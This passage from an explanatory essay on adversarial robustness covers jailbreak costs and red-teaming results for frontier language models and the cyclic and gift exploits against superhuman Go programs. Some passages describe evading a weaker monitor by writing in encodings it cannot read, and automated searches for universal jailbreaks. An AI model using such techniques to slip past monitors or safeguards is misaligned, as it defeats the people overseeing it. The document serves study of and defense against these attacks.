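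The later model might have been more capable, but a comparison within a single model suggests that capability explains little of the fortyfold difference. According to Davies, breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Since the model was the same, the thirtyfold gap came from where the developer had focused its defenses, such as extra training and separate programs that monitor conversations.

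Greater capability can even help the attacker. The institute describes a capable model paired with a weaker monitoring program. If the attacker writes to the model in a language or encoding that the monitor can't read, the monitor misses the request, but the model understands it where a less capable model might not.

FAR AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions. It uses an automated toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques and estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. To count as universal, an attack had to work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

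| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The costs differ by a factor of more than 240, even though all the models were near the front of the field. FAR AI attributes the gap to investment and argues that defenses competitors already use could close it for the weaker models. The dollar figures assume an attacker with this toolkit and little expertise. For some of the models, a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The institute's experts worked by hand and could invent new methods, so its success in breaking every system it had tested doesn't contradict the result for the two strongest models.

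Developers have also begun to train models to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained alongside a varied group of defending models, so that both sides improved together. KataGo's self-play lacked that variety, so both players tended to have the same blind spots. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

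OpenAI then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol. On a benchmark of direct prompt injections, the new model failed one sixth as often as GPT-5.5, released four months earlier (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI achieved this gain by training against attacks. The 84% figure also shows that attackers benefit when models become more capable, so a model whose defenses stayed the same would become easier to break as attackers improved.

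The newest models can still be broken. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a public contest in November 2026 in which success rates for attacks ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about nine attempts on average to break Nemotron and about 330 to break GPT-6.1 Terra. After 1,000 attempts, the chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra at least once would be 95%. A model that fails in 0.3% of attempts is therefore well protected against a casual attacker but poorly protected against one who can automate the attempts without getting caught.

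### Is the gap widening or closing?

Suppose researchers could plot capability and robustness on the same scale for each new generation of models. If robustness rose more slowly than capability, the gap would widen. If they rose at the same rate, robustness would lag by a constant amount. If robustness rose faster, the gap would eventually close, and sufficiently capable systems would be robust. The strong conclusion from Go is that robustness does not rise at all, which is an extreme case of a widening gap. The weak conclusion is compatible with all three patterns, as long as the gap has not yet closed.

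Capability and robustness have no common scale. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of the cybersecurity tasks models can complete doubles about every eight months. The time its experts needed to jailbreak a model rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. These figures don't show that robustness is growing faster than capability, because they measure different things and the second compares only two models in a heavily defended area.

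Howe and colleagues get around part of this problem by measuring attack and defense in the same unit, computation. Let D be the computation spent on adversarial training, and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Their results on the spam task roughly follow the pattern

A = k × D^s

The exponent s was below 1 for every model size. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would only double the compute the attacker needed. For any given model, the attacker therefore gains when both sides increase their compute at the same rate. But k was higher for larger models, so attacking them took more compute from the start. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. The trend comes from a spam filter with at most 12 billion parameters, however, so projecting it to the leading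 models of 2026 is guesswork.

The data suggest that the gap between capability and robustness widens when only capability improves. In both agent competitions, large differences in science scores came with small differences in robustness. The gap may be closing where developers have invested in strong defenses, as they have against biological misuse. But attackers have kept adapting, and Davies thinks the field is still far from able to stop determined ones.

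### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Some researchers think that robustness requires giving up some performance. FAR AI's essay cites a 2019 paper in which Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a classifier can't have both the highest accuracy on ordinary inputs and high robustness.

Suppose a program must sort images into two classes. One cue, the overall shape, gives the right answer 95% of the time, and an attacker cannot change it without visibly altering the image. The texture contains 10,000 other cues, which are faint and independent. Each averages +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, but varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, so a single cue is almost useless. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero in 99.9% of images.

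Now suppose an attacker shifts each faint cue by 0.06 in the wrong direction. The shifts are tiny compared with the normal variation, but together they move the average from +0.03 to −0.03, and a program that relies on the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A program that uses only the shape is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. In this example, the robust program is about five percentage points less accurate than the other when there is no attack.

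Real image classifiers have also lost accuracy when made more robust. According to the essay, a leading defense in 2022 reached 84% accuracy on unaltered images, which undefended classifiers had achieved four years earlier. The essay calls this a "robustness tax" and argues that the most capable systems at any given time may be especially vulnerable, because developers who don't sacrifice performance for robustness get ahead.

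In a zero-sum game the trade-off should mostly disappear. A policy that secures the fair value of the game against every opponent gives up nothing against a perfect opponent, since no policy can guarantee more, but it may do worse than it could against weak ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing at random is unexploitable but only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, while playing paper would win every time. In Go this loss should be small, because ordinary opponents make so many mistakes that a perfect player would beat them nearly every time.

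A real program might still lose some strength, because training time spent on rare positions is not available for common ones. The patch against the pass attack lowered KataGo's rating by about 30 points without search. Wang and colleagues found a similar loss at 2,048 visits per move, when the patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the original. The patch was a single rule, so broader protection could weaken a program more.

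KataGo's weakness is therefore hard to explain as a trade-off for its strength, which supports the view that Go is a favorable setting. Language models face a more serious trade-off. A model that refuses more requests is harder to misuse but also less useful to honest users. The UK AI Security Institute notes that developers may find it easier to defend areas with few harmless uses. Making a model more robust does not always make it less useful, though. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, adversarial training usually left accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged or improved it. The evidence so far also weighs against the prediction that the most capable systems would be especially vulnerable, since the most capable models in *AgentPerturb* held up better than the rest.

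### FAR AI's forecast from 2023

In the same essay, published in March 2023, FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that developers would solve the problem of robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. It gave a 45% chance that they would solve it afterward and a 35% chance that they never would.

The essay presents these numbers as subjective guesses, made after a decade of limited progress on defending image classifiers. The 20% rested on the hope of either an unexpected technical breakthrough or gradual gains in robustness as systems became more capable. The authors took seriously the idea that current systems are exploitable because they are still incompetent in important ways, and that truly intelligent systems would lose most of these weaknesses. They thought this more plausible if transformative AI was still decades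 away.

FAR AI also set a low bar for success. It would count robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller exploits remained, such as a trick that always got a system to give up an extra 10% in a trade. By that standard, raising the cost of an attack can be enough, and the best-defended models of 2026 are closer to meeting it than any model was in 2023. But someone planning serious harm can choose which model to attack, and in FAR AI's test two of the four leading models cost less than $300 to break.

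## Are the Go exploits a narrow quirk?

KataGo's losses would be much weaker evidence about other AI systems if they resulted from something peculiar to Go, to KataGo or to the way researchers attacked it. Skeptics have offered several such explanations since 2022, and researchers have tested some by changing one feature of a program and attacking it again.

### The scoring rules

The pass attack is a quirk of the rules, since it works only under computer scoring. It also provides little evidence about superhuman play, because a small amount of search defeats it.

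The cyclic attack wins by capture, which works the same way under every common version of the rules, so it doesn't depend on scoring. The choice of rules rarely changes the final score by more than a point or two, while a captured ring can be worth dozens.

### Other Go programs

KataGo shares its flaw with at least two other superhuman programs. Without any retraining, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

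The Elo formula, turned around, shows how far these rates exceed what such a weak player should manage. It gives the rating gap d that corresponds to a win rate p:

d = 400 × log₁₀((1 − p) / p)

For p = 0.035, the fraction is about 27.6 and d is about 576, so the adversary performed like a player rated about 576 points below ELF OpenGo. The gap to Leela Zero was about 475 points. The adversary's games against humans imply that its real gap to either program is in the thousands of points. A player rated 2,000 points below an opponent should win about one game in 100,000, but the adversary won about one in 29 against ELF OpenGo.

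In the games it won, the adversary captured a ring, as it does against KataGo. It did so even though its search modeled its opponents poorly, using KataGo's network to predict their replies. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero by hand at 100,000 visits per move. Wu gave ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three misjudged them badly. Tseng and colleagues report that the attack also works on Sai and two closed Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt.

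Other Go programs therefore share KataGo's weakness. But the open ones all use AlphaZero's combination of a convolutional network, self-play and tree search, and the closed ones probably do too. One of these shared components could be the cause, and the convolutional network was an early candidate.

### Wu's liberty-counting explanation

In each layer of a convolutional network, the values at a point on the board depend only on the previous layer's values at that point and its immediate neighbors. Information about a liberty ten points away therefore takes about ten layers to reach that point. In the LessWrong discussion of Pelrine's wins, Wu suggested that networks learn to count a group's liberties by passing numbers from stone to stone, and that this method goes wrong when the group forms a loop.

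Suppose 12 stones form a chain and each has one liberty of its own. (On a real board, neighboring stones often share liberties, and the network would need to correct for that.) In every layer, each stone passes its right-hand neighbor the sum of its own liberty and the last number it received from its left-hand neighbor. It does the same in the other direction. At each stone, the network estimates the group's total by adding that stone's own liberty to the latest numbers received from both sides.

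The fifth stone in the chain has four stones on its left and seven on its right. After seven layers, the counts reaching it from the two sides are 4 and 7, and adding its own liberty gives the correct total of 12. The total then stays at 12 because the chain has ends, so there are no more liberties to count.

If the two ends are joined, the 12 stones form a ring just large enough to surround a square of four enemy stones. The ring still has 12 liberties, but the reports no longer stop at an end. After 11 layers, each stone has received reports of the 11 others from the left and the same 11 from the right, so its total is 11 + 11 + 1 = 23. With more layers, the reports go around again.

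| Layers | Total at the fifth stone of the chain | Total at any stone of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 12 | 15 |
| 11 | 12 | 23 |
| 20 | 12 | 41 |

A program that counts 23 or 41 liberties has no reason to defend the ring, even as the opponent fills its real liberties one by one.

To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included. The same problem arises in code that explores a set of connected points, where a version that doesn't mark visited points is shorter and works until it reaches a loop. Wu argued that the more careful method uses more of the network's capacity, and that large vulnerable rings are too rare in ordinary games to make it worth learning. Small rings, such as the stones around a single enclosed point, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

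Wu had some evidence that the loop itself matters. When Wu edited misjudged positions to cut the ring open while keeping the group inside it surrounded, KataGo no longer misjudged them. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were inside or outside the ring. But these edits don't show that the network counts liberties twice, and nobody had traced its internal calculation. Wu was a little over 70% confident that convolutions and scarce data were the main reasons.

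The account also simplifies KataGo. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that KataGo, unlike the original AlphaZero, has components that combine information from the whole board within a single layer. But a summary of the whole board may not show which liberties belong to which group, so these components wouldn't necessarily correct the count.

### Go programs built on transformers

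If convolutions were the cause, a network without them should be much harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues tested this with the vision transformer described earlier, which can relate any two parts of the board within a single layer. They trained it from scratch through self-play. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals.

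At 65,536 visits, the transformer lost 78% of its games to a cyclic adversary retrained against it. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of their games at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where information has a shorter distance to travel. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions aren't the cause of the vulnerability, but say a much deeper transformer or another design might do better.

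One reader who had suspected that convolutions caused the vulnerability conceded the point when the team posted *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, on LessWrong in 2024. The reader added that the attack on the transformer looked different from the original, so the original might still depend partly on convolutions. Wu replied that the transformer attack still targeted a ring, and that it matters little which variant an adversary finds first.

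A network's design seems to affect how vulnerable it is to the cyclic attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares a purely convolutional network with a hybrid that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, both trained on the same million games between strong human players. Each network played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded 70.4% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the hybrid.

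That is a large improvement, but it was measured against the old adversary, which had trained against KataGo and never adapted to the hybrid. The hybrid also still evaluated rings poorly. Each network predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. The hybrid had mostly stopped making confident mistakes, but its average error was no better than the 1 that comes from predicting 0 every time.

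### Adding rings to the training data

The second part of Wu's explanation, the shortage of examples, suggests adding more of them to training. Since December 2022, KataGo's public training run has started some of its self-play games from positions with rings already on the board. These made up 0.08% of the games at first, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players sent in new examples.

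Against the original adversary the remedy worked completely, and KataGo stopped losing to it. But the researchers could train new adversaries against the improved networks, as Tseng and colleagues report:

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's training compute, as a share of KataGo's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the remedy | 4,096 | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% |
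| May 2023 | 4,096 | New cyclic | 13% | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | New cyclic | 13% | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | New cyclic | 13% | 27% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 6% | 91% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | New cyclic | 9% | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | New cyclic | 9% | 56% |

The team used different adversaries in 2023 and 2024, so the win rates in the table don't show that KataGo became easier to beat. Each win rate reflects only the weaknesses that one adversary found. The newest adversary lures KataGo into a longer and larger ring than the original did.

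The compute shares overstate how much compute the later attacks needed, because they include the training of every earlier adversary from which the team built the new one. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network used 3,671 GPU-days in total, but 3,378 of those went into training its predecessor. Adapting that predecessor took the other 293, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network.

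In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that a few examples aren't enough to teach the network to handle fights around rings, because these fights vary in so many ways. They differ in the size of the ring, the size of any enclosed space, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each side has, whether a third group is involved, and much else. Even ten such features with three possibilities each would give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play explores them thoroughly. The network doesn't apply enough of what it learns from ordinary fights to fights around rings.

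An amateur can nearly always make the right move against all the ring attacks that Tseng and colleagues found. That move is usually to capture the weak group inside the ring before the opponent completes the encirclement. None of these networks is therefore human-robust by the team's definition.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers had devoted a small share of the training to rings because they mainly wanted a strong player. Tseng and colleagues devoted a larger share. They started with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, and had the network play 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. When its results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat the new version. They ran this cycle nine times.

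In each round, the network quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against, though it rarely reached 100%. The last adversary, trained with 26% as much compute as the network, still won 59% of its games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they differed in details that hardly matter to a human defender, such as where the ring lay and what was inside it.

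With at least 16 visits per move, each network could typically still beat all the earlier adversaries, but it lost to new attacks. One LessWrong commenter had predicted instead that a network trained this way would keep learning to guard one corner of the board while forgetting how to guard another.

The team also trained two new adversaries against the final network. One started from an early snapshot that had not yet learned to attack rings. It still learned a ring attack, which produced the 81% win rate at 512 visits mentioned earlier. The other adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, using 9% of the compute used to train the network. Both did badly against heavier search, and the first won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The original adversary had easily coped with the same increase in search against the 2022 network, so the nine rounds did give some protection.

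They also cost some strength. The 2022 network's 66% win rate against the final one corresponds to a gap of about 115 rating points.

The experiment leaves some hope that enough data would solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, but that researchers would first need a way to generate attacks with much less compute. In the experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them.

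### The gift attack

KataGo had another serious weakness besides rings. One of the adversaries that the team trained against the December 2023 network won using a method they named the gift attack. KataGo places a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. Normally KataGo could then capture one stone in return, but the adversary has arranged the board so that this would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the superko rule forbids. KataGo can't recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

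The superko rule is part of KataGo's training, and the network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stayed the same when the superko rule changed. The rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and similar shapes occur harmlessly in real games. Wu's best guess is that the network learned that the shape is safe but never learned the exception.

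This attack is closer to a quirk of the rules than the cyclic attack is, and search fixes it more easily because the mistake is only two or three moves deep. But Tseng and colleagues point out that the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without the superko rule. As in the cyclic attack, KataGo relies on a judgment that is right in nearly every game, and the adversary steers toward the exceptions.

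### KataGo's newer networks

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that the added examples have led KataGo to correctly evaluate the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. Wu still calls this an unsolved research problem, because some unusual combination of features will always be missing from the training data.

Wu also gives a broader explanation there than the one about counting. An enclosed point is a real eye if it helps keep a group alive, and a false eye if the opponent can eventually force the owner to fill it. Players use a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false if the opponent holds two of the four points diagonal to it. But in a ring, the stones on either side of the point may also connect the long way around, which can make the eye real. Beginners get this wrong too, but they learn it after one explanation. Wu's account doesn't depend on convolutions, so the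 transformer's losses don't count against it.

KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. According to its training site, the developers released the first official transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them for self-play in late August. A transformer is now the strongest network in the public run. No one appears to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained adversary, and the most recent official network with available results dates from May 2024.

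The new networks might well do better, since they build on two more years of training and the hybrid tested by Ju and colleagues lost far less often than a convolutional network. But the vision transformer's losses are a reason for doubt. KataGo's published ratings can't show whether the new networks are harder to exploit, because they come entirely from games between KataGo networks, and nothing in those games particularly favors positions that expose a network's blind spots.

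### Self-play

Convolutions are not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely candidate. If neither copy of a program can exploit a ring, neither learns to defend one, and training can settle into a state where the flaw causes no losses.

Self-play has also left gaps in programs for other games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a program for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked that scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, for which researchers can compute the perfect move. The programs played well but not perfectly. Adding a solver's correct moves to the training brought them closer to perfect play, and on one size of Chomp board they played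 perfectly in the games tested. The network and search were evidently capable of better play than self-play alone had produced.

But the comparison by Ju and colleagues counts against this explanation. Their convolutional network learned from human games, without self-play, yet it confidently misjudged rings and lost 70% of its games to the adversary. It was much weaker than KataGo, so some of those losses may reflect poor play in general. Human players also seldom create large vulnerable rings, so a lack of examples may be enough to produce the flaw, whatever the source of the training games.

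A cleaner test would train two copies of the same network with equal compute, one through ordinary self-play and the other against a growing population of opponents, some trained specifically to beat it. Researchers would then train new adversaries against each copy, again with equal compute. If ring attacks beat both copies equally often, self-play would no longer be a good explanation. The nine-round experiment was a partial version of this test, but its network faced only nine adversaries, one after another, all variants of one strategy.

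Tseng and colleagues mention two methods that would suit such a test. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) repeatedly adds new strategies trained to beat a mixture of the old ones. DeepNash, which DeepMind built for the board game Stratego, changes the learning process to steer it toward a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Neither method has yet produced a Go program as strong as KataGo.

### The frozen opponent

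Another objection is that the flaw is real but the attacker had unrealistic advantages. The adversary trained on about a million games against an opponent that never learned from a loss. A person who lost the same way twice would start watching for it. An operator could likewise update a program after its first strange defeat, or refuse to let it play a million games against the same unknown opponent.

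The objection has some force against the training method but less against the finished attack, because an attacker can practice on one program and then use the attack on another. Pelrine did not need a million games against Leela Zero to beat it. The adversary also won games against ELF OpenGo and the vision transformer without practicing on either.

KataGo's developers updated their program, and each update stopped the attacks they knew about. The researchers then downloaded the new version and found another attack on that copy, which stayed the same however often the official version changed. Finding the attack on the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, or about a day on 300 GPUs if the work divides evenly.

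The experiments don't show whether a program that nobody can download would be beaten, because Tseng and colleagues leave defenses that change during an attack to future work. The objection therefore limits which systems the Go results apply to, but it doesn't explain the flaw.

### "A curiosity at best"

When the team described the attacks for general readers in 2023, one reader called the result a curiosity at best. The reader argued that the cause was probably already known, since it involved large loops on the board, and that new training would almost certainly fix it.

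Another participant agreed that people might find no more exploits in Go after a patch, but only because few would keep looking. This participant doubted that the first reader would offer odds of 1,000 to 1 against anyone finding another vulnerability in 50 researcher-years of work. The participant was also using Go only as an example, and suggested that in 2015 many people would have predicted that such exploits would work on image classifiers but not on game-playing programs, or at least not on vastly superhuman ones. The participant therefore argued that anyone who still expected enough training to solve the problem should say which systems would be free of it and when, preferably in a prediction that would take less than 50 researcher-years to check.

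Gleave joined the discussion and recalled that people had been just as divided before the project began. About half of those who offered an opinion thought the team was very unlikely to find a vulnerability in a superhuman Go program. The other half thought vulnerabilities obviously existed and demonstrating one was pointless. Both groups were usually very confident. The team considered canceling the training run that produced the cyclic attack, and continued it mainly because they had idle processors.

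Within about a year, a team of five had tested the skeptic's forecast that new training would fix the weakness. KataGo's developers had added examples of ring attacks to the training data, but the networks of December 2023 and May 2024 still lost to such attacks. The gift attack also showed that rings weren't the only problem. The forecast could still come true for the 2026 transformers.

Among the narrow explanations, scoring rules account only for the pass attack, and neither KataGo's particular design nor the use of convolutions fully explains the cyclic attack. The explanation that holds up best is that networks misjudge situations they have rarely met and learn each variant almost separately, whether self-play or something else keeps those situations rare. This is hardly peculiar to Go, since any system that learns from examples will have seen some situations far less often than others.

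## What game-playing programs can test about AI safety

If networks misjudge situations they have rarely encountered, other capable AI systems should have flaws like KataGo's. Games are a convenient place to look for them, and researchers have attacked programs for several games besides Go. The strength of the evidence from each attack depends largely on how good the program was, because a mediocre program may lose to a specially trained opponent simply because it plays badly.

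### What games make easy

Timbers, Bard and colleagues argue in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) that games suit safety research because failures have few consequences and researchers can repeat and control the experiments. Repeating a game many times also makes the results precise. For example, the cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, with a standard error of √(0.973 × 0.027 / 1,000), or about half a percentage point.

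A game also has a definite result. In Go, the score determines whether an attack succeeded, unless people dispute which scoring rules should apply, as they did with the pass attack. People who test language models have to judge whether an answer was harmful, and they may disagree.

Ratings put programs and humans on one scale, so researchers can check that a victim is superhuman before they attack it. Wang and colleagues point out that most earlier work on adversarial policies studied simulated robots that were below human level, and that the adversary could often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions.

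Open programs let researchers investigate why a failure happens as well as how often. The cyclic adversary trained against a series of opponents from KataGo's public archive. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activity on a ring position and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activity was similar until layer 26 of the network, where a few channels (separate maps of the board computed by the network) differed sharply. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels. These findings suggest where in the network to look for the cause of the mistake, but they don't explain it.

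In a small enough game, researchers can compute exactly how much a perfect opponent could gain against a program. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with linear programming, because a program can do well against fixed opponents by learning their quirks and still be easy to exploit. Researchers can also use these exact results to check an attack method before they use it on a larger game. In seven small games, the attacker built by Timbers and colleagues gained between 94.9% and 99.9% of what a perfect opponent could have against programs that played close to optimally.

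The same team compared two policies for Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. One policy always folds, and the other came from a few rounds of an algorithm that searches for unexploitable play. Their exploitability is almost identical, at 1 and 1.01, but the second policy was harder for the attacker to exploit. Experiments like this can measure how large a flaw is separately from how hard it is to find.

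### What games leave out

The rules of Go are the same in training and in use, so only the opponent can produce an unfamiliar situation, whereas a system that handles a company's accounts will meet new software, new laws and new kinds of customers. Go therefore tests only one source of surprise.

KataGo can't take instructions, so nothing in Go corresponds to a prompt injection. It also can't ask a question or refuse to continue, so attacks on it can't show whether those abilities would protect a system that has them.

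Go has a single goal, which makes failure easy to define. But most AI systems work with people, and *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* explains why the method used against KataGo fails in cooperative games. An adversary trained only to lower its partner's score can do so by not doing its share of the work. In one of the paper's examples, the adversary has a move that takes a point from both players whatever the partner does. The adversary will always choose that move, but the partner learns nothing from it because no policy could have scored better.

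To fix this, the paper allows only adversaries whose behavior would be the best response to some possible partner, which rules out pure sabotage. In the example, the partner then learns to vary its own moves, which guarantees it an average of half a point. Researchers who test an AI assistant must similarly choose which users to count as reasonable, and studying Go does not help them decide.

Language models also differ from game-playing programs trained mainly through self-play. They learn first from human writing, so they may have different blind spots.

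Finally, a loss at Go does almost no harm. Many enthusiasts and professionals have used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before they did. If money had been at stake, attackers would have had more reason to search for weaknesses, but KataGo's operators would also have had more reason to watch for strange games and fix the problems. The Go experiments can't show which side would have gained the advantage.

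Games are therefore more useful for refuting general claims than for estimating how often other systems will fail. A single superhuman program that makes a mistake a beginner would notice is enough to refute the claim that superhuman systems don't make such mistakes. But we can't use Go games, however many are played, to estimate the failure rate of an AI agent that reads email.

### The attack on a copy of AlphaZero

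Around the same time as the attacks on KataGo, Timbers and colleagues used much the same method to attack a private copy of AlphaZero.

The two versions of the victim program had learned to estimate their chances of winning in different ways. The stronger version won about 77% of the games between them, a lead of 207 rating points. But it was easier to exploit: the attacker won roughly 40% of its games against the stronger version and 20% against the weaker one. A developer who chose between them by playing them against each other would have picked the more vulnerable version.

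The attacker did much better when it trained in stages, with the victim's search rising from one visit per move to 800. According to Wang and colleagues, it then won 90% of its games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits.

Wang and colleagues estimate that AlphaZero at 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional and may be superhuman, so its strength is less certain than KataGo's. It is also unclear what the exploit was, because the paper hardly discusses how the attacker won. Gleave thought it differed from the cyclic attack, since a finished board in an earlier version of the paper didn't look as if anyone had captured a large ring. A reader replied that the earlier version had described a glitch in how AlphaZero judged passes near the end of the game. If so, the exploit may have more in common with the pass attack, which a simple rule could block.

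### Go positions with added stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, searched for positions that Go programs get wrong instead of training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones inside territory that already belonged to one side, where the stones should have made no difference. An altered position qualified only if KataGo's estimate of the winning chances, at 800 visits, stayed within 10 percentage points of its estimate for the original.

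The attack succeeded if the target program handled the original position correctly but made a large error on the altered one, either an estimate that was wrong by at least 50 points or a move that reduced its winning chances by at least 50 points.

Without search, all four programs in the study failed in more than 90% of the games when the researchers could add two stones. The researchers then tested KataGo with search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself. At 25 visits per move, they could cause errors in KataGo's evaluation of the position in 17 games and in its choice of move in all 19. At 50 visits, the numbers fell to 11 and 13.

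Playing strength only partly predicted robustness. KataGo was by far the strongest of the four programs and the hardest to trick into a bad move, but its estimates of who was winning were easier to upset than those of Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

Three amateur players examined 100 of the altered positions and quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of them. They recognized every bad move by a network without search as a mistake, but only 70% of the bad moves by programs that searched.

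This is a weaker test than the cyclic attack because the attacker can do things no opponent can, such as adding stones for both players and choosing from about 600,000 altered positions per game. As Wang and colleagues note, an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

The altered positions are also unnatural in a way that a human looking at the board wouldn't see. KataGo's network receives the most recent moves as well as the board, and the added stones appear among those moves as pointless plays. Lan and colleagues found that the networks relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged KataGo's predictions over two different orders of the same moves, the success rate of one-stone attacks on its choice of move fell from 84% to 58%.

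Lan and colleagues consider 50 visits enough for superhuman play, but Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo needs around 128 to surpass the best humans, so the victim was probably slightly below superhuman strength in these tests. Lan and colleagues also said they couldn't steer a program into the positions they had found, and left this as an open problem. The cyclic adversary has since done so for one family of positions, using only legal moves.

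*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) applied a similar idea to TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The method divides the field into 160 cells by ball position, repeatedly alters known situations, and keeps those in which TiZero does worst compared with a reference program. This maps TiZero's weak spots across the field, but the method sets up the situations directly, so it doesn't show that an opposing team could bring them about.

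### Fighting games

Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares five ways to train programs to play the fighting game Street Fighter II. The experiments first appeared in *FightLadder* (2024). Both players controlled the character Ryu, and the programs saw only the screen images.

Two of the methods train a pair of players against each other. In one of these, the two-timescale method, one player learns faster than the other. The remaining three methods keep a population of past or alternative players to practice against, which should make it harder for a blind spot to survive. These methods are PSRO, fictitious self-play, and league training. Fictitious self-play uses earlier versions of the program. League training, which DeepMind developed for the strategy game StarCraft II, includes players trained only to exploit the others.

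The researchers took the highest-rated player that each method had produced for each side of the screen, froze it, and trained a new opponent to beat it:

| Training method | Rating (left / right side) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right side) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
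| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Game's built-in player | 1395 / 1541 | Not tested |

On the left side, league training produced a player rated 600 points higher than independent learning did, a gap about as large as KataGo's lead over the best human. The exploiter's win rate against the stronger player was only two percentage points lower, so in this experiment a large gain in ordinary strength gave almost no protection against exploitation.

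However, none of these victims was superhuman. The game's built-in player could defeat most of them, and people beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether superhuman programs are exploitable, but they are more useful as evidence about defenses. Wang and colleagues had suggested that PSRO and league training might be more robust than ordinary self-play, but in Street Fighter neither came close to stopping a trained exploiter. Either might do better with far more computation.

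### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019 in a version of the game with a limited choice of characters. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. It was superhuman by the usual standard, yet some human teams still found ways to win, perhaps partly through skill. Pelrine's nine-stone handicap game rules out skill as an explanation for Go, but there is no comparable result for Dota 2.

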